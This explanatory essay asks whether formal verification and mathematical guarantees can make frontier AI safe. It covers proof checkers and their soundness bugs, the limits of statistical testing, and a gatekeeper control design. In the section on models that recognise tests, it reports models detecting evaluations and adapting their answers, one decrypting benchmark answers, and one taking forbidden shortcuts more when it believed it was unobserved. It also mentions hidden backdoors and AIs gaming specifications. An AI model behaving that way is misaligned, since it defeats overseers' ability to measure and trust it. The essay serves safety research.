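# Can formal verification and asymptotic proofs make frontier AI safe enough?

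## What does it mean to prove that an AI system is safe?

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system meets a written specification on every input the specification covers. Chip designers use it routinely, and engineers have applied it to aircraft controllers and security software. Some AI researchers now want a similar standard for the most capable AI systems, which would run only with a mathematical guarantee that they will not cause serious harm. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) named one family of these proposals guaranteed safe AI. Another family relies on asymptotic guarantees, which are proofs that a training method produces safe behaviour as training approaches some ideal result. The word "proof" covers several quite different things across these two families.

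A simple example is a one-line program that takes a requested speed x, in kilometres per hour, and returns the smaller of x and 100, which then goes to a car's motor. A specification is an exact mathematical statement of what a system must or must not do. For this program, it could be that the output is at most 100 for every x.

A tester would run the program on 50, on 130, perhaps on 100 itself, and compare each output with the specification. Each run checks one input. If x is a 64-bit number, there are about 18 billion billion inputs, and testing them all at a billion a second would take nearly 600 years. A proof needs two cases. If x is at most 100, the output is x, which is at most 100. If x is more than 100, the output is exactly 100. Every number falls under one of these cases, so the specification holds for all of them.

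The specification is too weak, though, because a program that always returned 0 would satisfy it and the car would never move. The engineer has to add a second clause requiring the output to equal x whenever x is at most 100. The original proof had no mistake in it, so more proving would not have exposed the gap. Someone had to compare the specification with what the car was meant to do.

The theorem also covers only the speed the program commands, not the speed at which the car travels. The motor holds the car at the commanded speed by reading a speed sensor. If the sensor reads 20 too low, a command of 100 makes the car travel at 120, even though the theorem is still true.

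### Proof assistants and certificates

Anyone can check two cases by eye. Proofs about real software are far longer, so people write them in a proof assistant, software such as Lean or Rocq in which a machine checks every step. In Lean, the first clause of the specification and its proof (for whole numbers) fit on one line:

`theorem at_most_100 (x : Nat) : min x 100 ≤ 100 := Nat.min_le_right x 100`

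The statement comes before the `:=` and the proof after it. The proof here is just the library fact that the smaller of two numbers is never larger than the second.

A proof can come from a person, an AI, or a "tactic", which is a small program that builds up proof steps. In each case, the result is a proof term, a full record of the argument in a simple core language, which a small program called the kernel checks. According to the Lean manual, the kernel does nothing else, so a bug in a tactic cannot by itself make a false theorem pass. The Rocq manual calls this design the de Bruijn criterion. It keeps the part that users must trust small and clearly bounded, however complicated the rest becomes.

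Lecture notes from MIT (2026) draw a comparison with cryptography, where one party produces a certificate, a short piece of evidence for a claim, and another party checks it with little computation. A proof certificate does the same for a theorem. This appeals to people worried about AI because the checker doesn't need to trust the proof's author or understand how the author found the proof.

### The object, the property and the assumptions

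Every guarantee involves an object, a property proved of that object, and the assumptions the proof needs. For the limiter, the object is the one-line program and the property is the two-clause specification. Two of the assumptions are that the compiler translates the line faithfully and that the processor compares numbers correctly.

A larger case shows how much can hide in each part. In early 2026 AI agents wrote a version of zlib, a common compression library, in Lean and proved it correct. Lean's chief architect, de Moura (2026), in *Lean*, summed up the result: "Not tested. Proved. For every possible input." The theorem itself, which kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* reproduces, is more modest. For any data under one gigabyte, decompressing the compressed data gives back the original. (A "compressor" that left its input untouched would satisfy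 that theorem too.)

The blog then reports a test in which an AI agent attacked the code for about 19 hours with fuzzers, programs that feed software huge numbers of malformed inputs. About 105 million runs found no memory errors in the verified code, a remarkable result for software of this type, but they found two bugs elsewhere. The component that reads archive headers crashed on a 156-byte file whose header gave a size of several exabytes. The Lean runtime, the C++ code that every compiled Lean program depends on, had a buffer overflow, a fault that lets a program write past the end of its memory. Nobody had proved anything about the header reader, so it was outside the object of the proof. The runtime's correctness was one of the proof's assumptions, and the overflow showed that this assumption was false.

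### Soundness and completeness

A proof system is sound if everything it proves is true, and complete if it can prove everything that is true. The same terms apply to a verifier, the procedure that establishes that a system meets its specification. Either property is easy to achieve without the other, since a verifier could be sound by rejecting every program or complete by approving every program.

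Practical verifiers are often sound but incomplete. Suppose x lies between 0 and 200, and the limiter now computes its output as x minus the larger of x − 100 and 0, which gives the same results as before. A verifier that tracks only the range of each quantity finds that x − 100 lies between −100 and 100. The larger of that and 0 then lies between 0 and 100, so the output lies between −100 and 200. These bounds are correct, but they don't show that the output never exceeds 100, because the verifier doesn't track that the same x appears twice. It must therefore return "unknown" even though the program is safe.

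Incompleteness of this kind makes a checker less useful, since safe systems stay switched off. Unsoundness is much worse, because a certificate for a dangerous system then looks exactly like a certificate for a safe one. In practice, the soundness of a checker is also an assumption. According to Openwall (2026), a security mailing list, someone published a supposed Lean disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about sequences of whole numbers, on July 25, 2026. Lean's kernel accepted it, and so did nanoda, an independently written checker. The Lean (2026) release notes for July 28 trace the problem to a bug in how the kernel handled certain nested data types, which let a malicious program obtain a "proof" of any statement. Nanoda had a different bug, and a single proof could exploit both.

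Lean's developers released a fix that day. Six weeks later, the security firm Trail of Bits published *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), in which it used another bug, present in every stable version up to 4.33.1, to make Lean mark a bogus short proof as checked.

A mathematician working in good faith is unlikely to stumble on such bugs, but an AI system under pressure to produce proofs that pass might. The Lean manual's chapter on validating proofs puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the same class as malicious ones. For the riskiest cases, it recommends writing the theorem statement in a trusted file, building the proof in an isolated environment, and running more than one checker on the result. Even then, the user must assume that the isolation holds, that no bug affects all the checkers at once, and that the statement means what its author thinks it means.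 One remedy is to verify the checker. *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2026) used Lean to prove parts of a Lean kernel correct, and the work exposed one soundness bug.

### What a frontier model is

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model among the most capable of its time, usually a very large neural network. A neural network passes its input through many layers of simple arithmetic that depends on a vast collection of learned numbers called weights. Developers expose the network to billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm, not a person, adjusts the weights to reduce the network's mistakes (*International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025) note in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* that neural networks are commonly viewed as programs that emerge from data.

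Most of these models produce text in small pieces called tokens. Given the text so far, the network computes a probability for every possible next token. The software running the model typically draws one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats. The weights therefore determine a probability distribution over whole responses, as Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025) stress in *BEAVER*. The same prompt may produce a harmless reply ninety-nine times and a harmful one the next.

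People also rarely use a model on its own. ChatGPT, for example, combines several models with a chat interface, filters and web access. Developers are also increasingly building agents. They connect a model to a browser, a memory and a computer's controls, so that its outputs become actions, and let it pursue a goal over many steps with little supervision.

Someone wrote the speed limiter's one line of code for a reason, and the proof follows that reason, splitting into cases exactly where the program does. Nobody planned a network's weights this way, so a proof has to work through the raw arithmetic or find structure that nobody put there deliberately. There is also no specification to start from, because training data provide examples of good outputs but don't define a rule for all inputs.

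Sometimes one can still write an exact rule. Cordeiro and colleagues give the example of robustness. A network f is robust around an input x̂ if, for every x within a small distance ε of x̂, the output f(x) lies within a small distance δ of f(x̂). But this rule covers every x near x̂, including inputs that appear in no data set, so a network cannot learn it from data alone. The researchers also point out that verifiers may treat the network's numbers as exact real numbers, whereas the network that runs rounds them, so a proof may describe a slightly different network from the one in use.

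### Four kinds of claim

Researchers use "guarantee" for at least four kinds of claim about such systems. One is an exact proof, like the limiter's, which shows that the property holds on every input the specification covers, given the assumptions.

A proof that bounds a probability is just as rigorous. Wadhwa and colleagues built a tool that takes one prompt and explores the tree of possible responses, most probable branches first. It applies a fixed test to each complete response, such as a scan for insecure code, and adds the response's probability to a running total of passes or failures. Suppose responses carrying 90% of the probability have passed, 4% have failed and 6% remain unexplored. The chance of a passing response must then lie between 90% and 96%, with no sampling error. They ran the tool on open models with 4 to 70 billion weights, which is impressive, but each bound covers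 only one prompt, and "passing" means only that a response passed the chosen test.

A statistical estimate is based on samples, so it can be wrong by chance. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that covers a million miles without a test driver stepping in, from which we may conclude that it probably fails less than once per million miles. That conclusion is a little too strong, because a car that fails once per million miles on average would still have about a 37% chance of completing a million miles without a failure. At 95% confidence, the test supports only a limit of roughly three failures per million miles. The estimate also holds only for conditions like those of the test, and Dalrymple and colleagues point out that human drivers may become more aggressive around such cars once they are used to them.

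Sampling has the advantage of working on large models without access to the weights. Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, want regulators to issue certificates based on it. They cite a comparison on aircraft collision-avoidance networks of about 300 neurons, which are small enough for exact calculation. The sampling method came within 1% of the exact answer in under 16 minutes, while the exact method took hours. They acknowledge that the reliability of such methods depends on how the samples are drawn. Their method also doesn't account for deliberate attacks, which is a large omission for a system that strangers will try to break.

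The terms used do not always make the difference clear. In *C-SafeGen* (2026), "certified" safety means that the true risk stays under a computed bound with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is the accepted chance that the bound is wrong. A claim can also combine exact and statistical results. Wadhwa and colleagues computed an exact bound for each adversarial prompt they sampled, but they had to sample to draw conclusions about a whole population of such prompts. Their finding that at least 42% of the population was risky, on every task and model they tried, therefore has a confidence level of 95%.

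A guarantee in the limit holds only as some quantity, such as data or computing power, grows without end. For example, someone might train a network to imitate the speed limiter and prove that after n examples its output exceeds 100 by at most C/n, for some fixed number C. The excess shrinks towards zero as n grows, but real training always stops at some n, and an engineer who doesn't know C can't promise that the output will stay below 101 at that point. Some theorems about debate, a training method in which AI systems argue over an answer before a weaker judge, give this kind of guarantee.

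Dalrymple and colleagues define guaranteed safe AI broadly enough to include exact proofs, probability bounds and asymptotic guarantees. A buyer of a "guaranteed safe" system would still have to ask which kind of guarantee it has.

### The model, its outputs and the software around it

The buyer should also ask what the guarantee applies to. A proof about the model itself applies to its weights, and therefore to every response to every prompt that the specification covers. This is the most ambitious kind of guarantee, but it is fragile because further training changes the weights and the proof no longer applies.

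A proof about an output concerns one thing the model has produced. If a model writes a program and a proof that the program meets its specification, a checker can accept them even if no one understands how the model works. For the compression library, AI agents wrote the code and the proofs, and no one proved anything about the agents. The approach works only where people can specify a good output exactly, which is feasible for a compression routine and very hard for medical advice.

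A proof can also be about the software around the model, which includes the operating system it runs on, the barriers that isolate it, and the filters on its inputs and outputs. Most of this is ordinary hand-written code, and engineers have verified substantial pieces of such code, including seL4, the core of an operating system. The speed limiter is also software of this kind. If a frontier model drives the car and its speed commands pass through the limiter, the theorem guarantees that the commanded speed never exceeds 100, whatever the model's weights are. The theorem doesn't cover steering, so the model could still drive the car into a wall at 60.

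## How much safety do the advocates ask for, and why do they think only proof can supply it?

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, uses nuclear power as a benchmark for the risk he would accept. In an interview, *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks* (2025), he argued that if an acceptable chance of a meltdown is 1 in 10 million per year, then an acceptable chance of human extinction must lie between 1 in 100 million and 1 in a billion. Shortform's summary of a podcast interview with him gives the limit as less than 1 in 100 million a year.

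Russell concludes that today's AI systems are 100,000 to a million times too dangerous. In the interview, this appears alongside AI company heads' estimates of the chance of catastrophe, such as 10% by Sundar Pichai of Google and 25% by Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Spreading a 10% chance over a century gives 0.1% a year, which produces Russell's ratio. These estimates are personal guesses, so the ratio is too, but the limit on acceptable risk doesn't depend on them.

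Russell also told NDTV that governments should set an acceptable level of risk for each type of consequence. Dalrymple and colleagues, including Russell, similarly propose that society set a maximum yearly rate for harmful events of each size, which engineers call a societal risk curve. Developers of sufficiently capable or risky systems would have to show that they stay within those limits. Dalrymple and colleagues want the standards for AI systems to be at least as strict as those for certifying equally critical aircraft, nuclear plants and medical devices.

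In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) ask for "extremely high confidence" in the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks. They argue that anyone who wants to be sure an AGI never lies, escapes or invents bioweapons should run only versions that provably meet those requirements. Such a system would have a failure rate of zero, as long as the proof's assumptions held.

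Other industries have long set limits of this kind for computers. Littlewood and Strigini collected several in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993) and added two from British nuclear power in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011). A "demand" in the table is an occasion when a reactor needs its protection system to act.

| Failure | Highest acceptable rate |
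|---|---|
| Human extinction caused by AI (Russell) | 1 in 100 million to 1 in a billion per year |
| Nuclear meltdown (Russell) | 1 in 10 million per year |
| Protection system of the Sizewell B reactor | 1 in 10 million per demand |
| Protection system of the proposed UK EPR reactor | 1 in a billion per demand |
| Catastrophic failure condition in a civil airliner | 1 in a billion per hour |
| Safety-critical processor for urban trains | 1 in a trillion per hour |

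A year has about 8,800 hours, so Russell's figure of 1 in 100 million per year is roughly 1 in a trillion per hour, about as strict as the train limit and a thousand times stricter than the airliner limit. His figure also covers the whole world at once, whereas the airliner limit applies to each aircraft. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that a critical system that just meets the airliner limit still has about a 10% chance of failing at least once in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. An airline that loses one aircraft can ground and repair the others.

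### The argument for proof

Both papers argue that testing cannot reach such levels and that mathematical guarantees can. As a list of premises, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. Some failures of a highly capable AI system would be irreversible, so nobody could correct the system afterwards.
2. Tests cover only a small sample of the situations that the system will meet.
3. A capable system may behave differently when it recognises a test.
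4. Attackers will search for the cases that the testers missed.
5. Therefore, only a proof can justify enough confidence to run such a system.

The advocates want evidence of safety in advance largely because a single AI failure could wipe out humanity or permanently disempower it, leaving no chance to learn from the mistake. Bridge engineers were able to study their early failures. About 25% of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, Dalrymple and colleagues report, and better theory later brought the rate below 0.4% per decade. Even that is about 1 in 2,500 per bridge per year, far above Russell's limit.

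Testing before release has often missed problems. ChatGPT went through several months of detailed evaluation, but users got round its safety precautions within a day of its release. Dalrymple and colleagues also point out that a malicious developer could plant a backdoor, a hidden trigger for bad behaviour, that is cryptographically hard to detect without knowing the trigger.

A low failure rate gives less protection against attackers than against accidents. Suppose one prompt in 100 million unlocks a dangerous behaviour. Ordinary users would seldom stumble on it, but an attacker has to find it only once and can then use it every day. Tegmark and Omohundro expect AGIs to search for prompts like this themselves, as skilfully as the best human hackers. They argue that malicious AGIs will very likely find the vulnerabilities unless a proof of safety exists, in which case intelligence won't help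 the attacker, because no system can do what is provably impossible.

They would require proofs from other software and machines as well as from the AI. Their example is a terrorist group that uses an AGI to design a virus, orders the DNA from a laboratory and spreads the virus with drones. Under their scheme, the design software would produce a molecule only with a proof that the molecule is safe for people. The DNA synthesis machine and the drones would also need proofs before they could run. Even the computer chips would run only proof-carrying code, which is software that comes with a formal proof that it meets its specification.

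The advocates expect neural networks to help discover algorithms and write the code and proofs. The finished, proved programs would run without neural networks, whose workings the advocates consider too messy. Their "provably safe AGI" is therefore a different kind of system from today's frontier models.

### How many tests would be enough?

Simple mathematics supports the second premise. Suppose a system fails on a fraction p of the inputs it receives, and testers draw n inputs independently from the same source. The chance that all n tests pass is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−pn) when p is small. If all the tests pass, the testers can rule out, with 95% confidence, any p that would have made this result less than 5% likely. Since e^(−3) is about 5%, that means any p above about 3/n.

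Testers therefore need about 300 million tests without a failure to show that p is below 1 in 100 million. A developer might manage that for a chatbot, but a failure rate of 1 in 100 million still means ten failures a day for a service that answers a billion requests a day. Russell's limit is a yearly rate for the whole world, so each test would be a year in which the world runs on these systems and survives, and testers would need about 300 million such years.

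Aviation engineers have faced this problem too. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper by NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, considers a flight computer that is allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour mission. At that rate, it would fail about once in 10 billion hours, so testing one copy until it failed would take 1.14 million years on average. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take an average of 114 years to produce the first failure.

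Testing remains impractical even if programmers fix bugs as they find them. Butler and Finelli took data from an earlier experiment in which programmers tested a program, repaired it after each failure and tested it again. Between the first repair and the sixth, the failure rate fell from 98% of inputs to under 0.1%. Butler and Finelli extended the trend and found that the program would need 23 repairs to reach the required rate. Finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years, because each remaining bug causes failures less often than the last. For the other five programs, the figure ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

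Littlewood and Strigini reached the same conclusion with a Bayesian argument, which concerns how an observer's beliefs should change with the evidence. An observer who starts with no opinion about a program and then watches it run for 1,000 hours without failure should give it only a 50% chance of running another 1,000. To expect a billion hours without failure, the observer needs to have seen a billion. Someone who expects a million after testing for 1,000 must have more or less expected a million before the test. Littlewood and Strigini also cite data on large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in some 5,000 years of running time.

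Slow systems are an exception. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a program receives only one input a day, and testers can run each input in a tenth of a second, about 1.3 years of testing would be enough to meet the same target. In 2011 Littlewood and Strigini agreed that cheap computing had made very long simulated tests feasible. The doubt is then whether the simulator is realistic and whether the program that marks the answers is correct. An AI system that made one major decision a day might be testable this way, but only if the simulated decisions were like the real ones and the AI system couldn't tell them apart.

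### Models that recognise tests

Frontier models can increasingly tell when they are being tested. In December 2026, OpenAI said that its newer models often notice tests and may then give the answers that evaluators expect, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026). Models can recognize a test from inconsistent data or unrealistic responses from simulated tools. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) reports that in some runs of BrowseComp, which measures how well a model finds obscure information on the web, Claude Opus 4.6 worked out which benchmark it was taking and decrypted the answers.

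A model may recognise a test without behaving differently because of it, so researchers have tried changing what the model believes. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task that offered a forbidden shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34% of runs. When the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same line lowered the earlier Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%. This was a couple of days' work on one environment, and peralice calls it very tentative.

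Anthropic tried a more direct method, according to one of its system cards (the reports that accompany new models) quoted in *Igor Ivanov’s Shortform*. Its researchers suppressed a pattern of internal activity linked to recognising tests. The model then spoke less about being in a test and misbehaved moderately more often. This suggests that its ordinary test results had somewhat understated its misbehaviour. It also shows that testers can at least partly correct for this.

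In the most careful comparison, *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (2026), Hsu and Arnesen, two researchers at OpenAI, compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in comparable real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for changed the results a great deal, and correct and incorrect descriptions had opposite effects. These models therefore looked less safe than they were because of what they took the test to be about.

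That is reassuring about these six models but not about the method. The 3/n rule works only if the test inputs are representative of real use, and a gap between the two in either direction makes it unreliable. OpenAI can measure that gap for ordinary mistakes because it has records of ordinary use, but nobody has such records for an irreversible catastrophe.

If a model recognises 99% of its tests and behaves perfectly in those, only 3 million of 300 million clean results show how it behaves when it thinks the situation is real. The bound then rises from 1 in 100 million to 1 in a million. If the model recognises every test, the results support no bound. METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models, examined OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which reasoned about its test environment. METR (2026) wrote that it might become more worried if future models showed far fewer signs of bad behaviour,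 because they might have learned to evade detection.

### Does it follow that only proof will do?

The premises about testing are well supported, and they show that testing alone cannot justify a claim like Russell's. They don't establish the conclusion, though, because they leave open whether anyone can produce a proof, and an unavailable proof can't justify the claim either.

Some researchers doubt that anyone can produce such a proof. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who very much doubts that anyone could design an AGI and prove in advance that it would never stray far from its original goal, except for a fictitious design that needs infeasible computing power. This is an expert's intuition and not a theorem, but it is up to the people who want to make proofs compulsory to show that they are feasible. Tegmark and Omohundro partly accept that burden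 and point to rapid progress in automated theorem proving. Their case still depends on replacing neural networks with programs that do the same work and are easier to verify.

The title of their paper calls provable safety "the only path to controllable AGI". The abstract makes a weaker claim, that provable safety is the only path which *guarantees* safe, controlled AGI. If a guarantee means a proof, the abstract's claim is close to true by definition. To support the title's claim, they would have to rule out every other way of making AI controllable, and showing that testing is weak doesn't do that.

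A proof also doesn't fully solve the original problem, because its assumptions may be false. Littlewood and Strigini suggest estimating the chance that each assumption holds and, to be cautious, counting the system as failed whenever one doesn't. A flawless proof whose assumptions have a 1 in 10,000 chance of being false then supports a failure probability of about 1 in 10,000. Supporting a figure of 1 in 100 million would require the chance of a false assumption to be that low. The evidence for many assumptions, such as that a sensor reads correctly or that a description of human behaviour is accurate, comes from observation and testing, so the 3/n rule applies to them too.

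A proof removes one very large source of doubt, the inputs nobody tried, and makes the remaining sources explicit. That is valuable, especially against attackers. But statistics on how well proof works are hard to find. Littlewood and Strigini complained in 2011 that nobody collected evidence on how often a "proved" property turned out to be false. Butler and Finelli, who were critical of statistical testing, acknowledged that experiments cannot show whether formal verification or redundant software gives better results at these extreme levels. The choice therefore has to rest on extrapolation or on reasoning without experiments.

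Dalrymple and colleagues make a more careful claim than Tegmark and Omohundro. They say that high confidence needs a quantitative guarantee based on empirical arguments, theoretical arguments or both, but they expect that more dangerous systems will need an explicit mathematical model of the AI's surroundings. Society could also refuse to run a system whose safety nobody can show, or openly accept a higher risk. Littlewood and Strigini regard accepting a higher risk as a political choice, which engineers shouldn't disguise by stretching their evidence.

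### Redundancy, margins and experience

An obvious reply to the advocates is that other industries reach low failure rates without proving everything. Aviation is a poor precedent for requiring proof. The airliner failure limit of 1 in a billion per hour excluded software faults, and the certification guidelines of the time set no numerical target for software errors because no method could confirm that software met one. Littlewood and Strigini paraphrase the policy as requiring a very low failure probability and then accepting "some other, insufficient method of certification". Britain's Civil Aviation Authority certified the Airbus A320, which depends on software to fly, although *Design for validation* quotes the authority's head of avionics admitting that it could not fully verify that software.

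Tegmark and Omohundro's analogy between their scheme and drug regulation has a similar weakness. In drug regulation, a company must "prove" to government experts that a drug is safe enough, but it does this with clinical trials, which are statistical tests on a sample of patients. The analogy supports having a demanding regulator, but not requiring a mathematical proof.

Redundancy is one of several ways industries go beyond what they can test directly. If two components each miss 1 attack in 10,000 and their failures are independent, both miss the same attack only 1 time in 100 million. Dalrymple and colleagues accept this reasoning and suggest using several different models to detect malicious inputs. But the calculation holds only if the failures are independent. Butler and Finelli consider three versions of a program that vote once a second, each wrong one time in a million. The trio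 fails about once in 100 million hours if the failures are independent, but if they aren't, the chance of failure in any hour could be as high as about 1%.

Experiments suggest that independent failure is a poor assumption for software. In the best-known one, which Butler and Finelli describe, researchers ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found that versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. This is partly because some inputs are harder than others, so when one version fails on an input, the rest are more likely to fail on it too, and an attacker will look for those inputs.

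Safety margins also carry over badly to software. An engineer can build a bridge to hold several times its expected load, because a beam that holds ten tonnes will also hold nine. Littlewood and Strigini note that software usually has no quantity like load. It fails on particular combinations of events that nobody anticipated, and there is no general way to make a program "stronger" than the inputs it will meet.

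Operating experience is the best evidence where it is practical to collect. The Bell telephone switches in the United States reportedly kept to a limit of three minutes of downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990. Designers can also change a trusted product in small steps and watch each version for a long time. The advocates reply that experience is good evidence only while the future resembles the past. Dalrymple and colleagues think we should assume that it won't, since powerful AI is likely to create unprecedented situations. If the first serious failure is irreversible, a long clean record can end without any warning that engineers could use.

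This answer is a strong objection to relying on redundancy or experience to reach 1 in 100 million for a general-purpose system, but a much weaker one to the way the nuclear industry has used these methods. Under British guidelines in the early 1990s, engineers were never to assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands, so plant designers had to get the remaining safety from separate mechanisms that didn't depend on that software. The same approach for AI would mean keeping a frontier model out of positions where a single error of its own could be catastrophic. That may make the model much less useful, and it becomes harder as a model grows more capable of getting round the mechanisms.

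Proof can help show that such a design is safe without being the only evidence. Burns and Littlewood, in *Reasoning about the Reliability of Multi-Version, Diverse Real-Time Systems*, advocate systems with two different channels and a method of analysis that doesn't require anyone to measure how the channels' failures are related. Their paper builds on earlier work on pairs in which one channel has a low failure rate and the other is simple enough that it may contain no faults. Proofs suit the second channel because they are evidence about whether a program has faults, not about how often it fails. A car driven by a well-tested model, with a small verified speed limiter, already has roughly this design.

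## How would a world model, a specification and a verifier work together?

The speed limiter's theorem covers commanded speeds but not whether anyone gets hurt. Proving a theorem about outcomes requires a mathematical description of how commands lead to events, which Dalrymple and colleagues call a world model. Their design for guaranteed safe AI combines a world model with a safety specification and a verifier.

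### What each part takes in and gives out

The world model takes a state of the world and an action by the AI system. It returns the probabilities of the states that could follow and of what the system would then observe. For a self-driving car, the state might include the position and speed of everything nearby, and the action might be a steering angle and a speed.

The model can also return a set of probability distributions, which helps when nobody can give a reliable probability, such as the chance that a particular pedestrian will step off the kerb. The model can instead allow the pedestrian to move in any direction at up to 3 metres per second, and the verifier then has to show that the car is safe for every such movement. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest modelling people this way, because a readable and highly accurate model of human behaviour would itself be an AGI. However, a wide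 set makes safety harder to prove, so the car may have to drive very slowly past every pavement.

The specification takes a world model and the AI system's policy, the rule the system uses to choose actions from what it has observed. The specification returns a number between 0 and 1, such as the probability of a collision in the next hour. Many of the reward functions that developers use in training always offer more reward for doing more, whereas a system can satisfy a specification completely and then have nothing to gain by doing more.

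The verifier computes or estimates this number, often as a range, and the system passes if the whole range is acceptable. The guarantee can then take this form:

**For every world model m in M, Pₘ(the system violates the specification) ≤ ε**

Here M is the stated set of world models, Pₘ is the probability according to model m, and ε is the highest acceptable probability. Pₘ accounts for chance events with known odds, such as a burst tyre, while M covers matters with unknown odds, such as the pedestrian's choices. If ε is 0, the verifier has proved that no violation can happen in any of the models.

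The guarantee doesn't cover a world that differs from every model in M. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple way to allow for this. If the model's probability of being wrong at each step is at most q, a system that is perfectly safe according to the model stays safe for n steps with probability at least (1 − q)ⁿ. With one-second steps and a q of one in a million, this lower bound is about 92% for one day. Whether anyone can build models accurate enough for critical uses is a separate dispute.

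### Grades of rigour

Dalrymple and colleagues grade the ways of building each part by how much safety they would give if they worked.

| Level | World model | Specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None, only assumptions implicit in the training data | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | A trained simulator that nobody can inspect | Human judges rate the system | Ad hoc tests |
| 2 | Machine-learned causal models, tested against human-made ones | Plain language that an AI interprets | Standardised tests |
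| 3 | Causal models that experts have fully audited | Handwritten rules for a few limited properties | Tests that fill a template at random |
| 4 | Models proved consistent with the laws of physics | Logical rules, with neural networks linking their terms to the world | Fuzzing guided by the system's outputs |
| 5 | None needed, because the specification covers all possible worlds | Rules that AI writes and people audit | Fuzzing guided by internal states too |
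| 6 | | Handwritten rules for comprehensive safety | Sampling that would cover every input if it ran forever |
| 7 | | Everything people might want, in every context | The same, but searching the likeliest trouble spots first |
| 8 | | | The same, with a known limit on what remains uncovered at any time |
| 9 | | | A sound upper bound on the probability of failure |
| 10 | | | The same, with a proof short enough for people to read |

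The speed limiter's world model is at level 5, because its theorem holds in any world, and its verifier is at level 10. Its specification is only at level 3. A guarantee can therefore be unimportant even when two of its three parts have high grades.

Dalrymple and colleagues say that strong guarantees need a verifier at level 8 or above. They put the best automated evaluations of 2024 at level 3. The step from 7 to 8 matters because a level 7 method becomes reliable only in the limit, whereas a level 8 method shows how much doubt remains when someone stops it.

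Engineers could mix levels of rigor in one system, such as by modeling a car's sensors very rigorously and its passengers only loosely. They have long written world models by hand for aircraft controllers, but this is impractical for something like an economy. Dalrymple and colleagues propose having language models write the world model as a readable program that experts can audit. Another option is to learn many rival theories from observations and weight each by how well it fits them.

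Specifications can be easier to write for a whole system than for its parts. Nobody has an exact rule for what counts as a pedestrian in a camera image, so a self-driving car's image recogniser has no complete specification. "The car never touches another object" is much easier to state, if the world model includes the objects' positions.

### The gatekeeper

The gatekeeper is the component that stands between an untrusted AI and the world. The fullest description of it comes from ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2025), a call for proposals from the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a public body that funds ambitious research. Together with the monitoring that Dalrymple and colleagues recommend, the procedure runs as follows:

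1. Human experts write and audit the world model and the specification, with help from AI assistants of at most human level.
2. A more powerful AI, which is too dangerous to release, works on a task in isolation. It produces a solution, such as a controller for a machine, and a proof certificate.
3. A small trusted checker tests the certificate against the world model and the specification.
4. If the certificate is valid and the proved risk is below the threshold, the solution goes into use. Otherwise the gatekeeper rejects it, and a simple backup controller runs the machine.
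5. While the solution is in use, a monitor compares what happens with the world model. If they disagree, the backup takes over.

The gatekeeper carries out steps 3 and 4. (ARIA often uses "gatekeeper" for the whole arrangement, including the AI assistants.) It doesn't matter how the powerful AI works or what it wants, because an invalid certificate fails the check no matter who wrote it. Older proposals for "boxing" an AI instead mostly restrict its channels of communication. If a boxed AI can only send text, a person still has to judge the text, and may judge it badly.

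Isolation remains essential, though, because the certificate covers only what passes through the gate. A malicious AI could also choose a solution that meets the specification but causes harm the specification doesn't rule out. In ARIA's design, the certificate must show that the solution is unique as well as correct, so the AI has no alternatives to choose from.

A backup is necessary because switching a system off is sometimes dangerous, such as when it is controlling a moving car. The backup can perform poorly as long as it is safe in a wider range of situations than the main controller. A car's backup might just brake gently and pull over.

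The gatekeeper can check a controller once, before use, or check each action as the controller proposes it. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), the founding thesis of ARIA's programme, notes that checking every possible case in advance can take exponentially more computation as systems grow. A check during use only has to cover the current situation, but it must finish in time. If a car's controller chooses 20 actions a second, the gatekeeper has at most a twentieth of a second to check each one.

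The outputs need not be controllers. In one example from Dalrymple and colleagues, a language model translates a program from C into Rust, which prevents many memory errors. The specification requires the new program to behave like the old one and to be free of certain types of vulnerability. The world model only has to describe the permitted inputs and what an attacker can do. A gatekeeper for DNA synthesis would need a much larger world model that relates molecular structures to disease.

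### Why checking a proof is easier than finding one

Suppose a proof has 50 steps, with 10 plausible moves at each step. Someone looking for the proof faces 10⁵⁰ possible sequences, far too many to try. A checker only has to check that each of the 50 steps in a single given sequence follows the rules.

Dalrymple and colleagues say that a few hundred lines of human-written code can check the proofs. As with Lean's kernel, people need to understand only that code, so level 9 is enough for formal proofs.

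Checking a proof takes little compute, but the AI has to find one first. If it can't, the gatekeeper would reject every controller, however safe, and the backup would run all the time.

### An example: balancing a power grid

Dalrymple's thesis lists grid balancing as one possible early demonstration. The example below is far simpler than a real grid and uses invented numbers.

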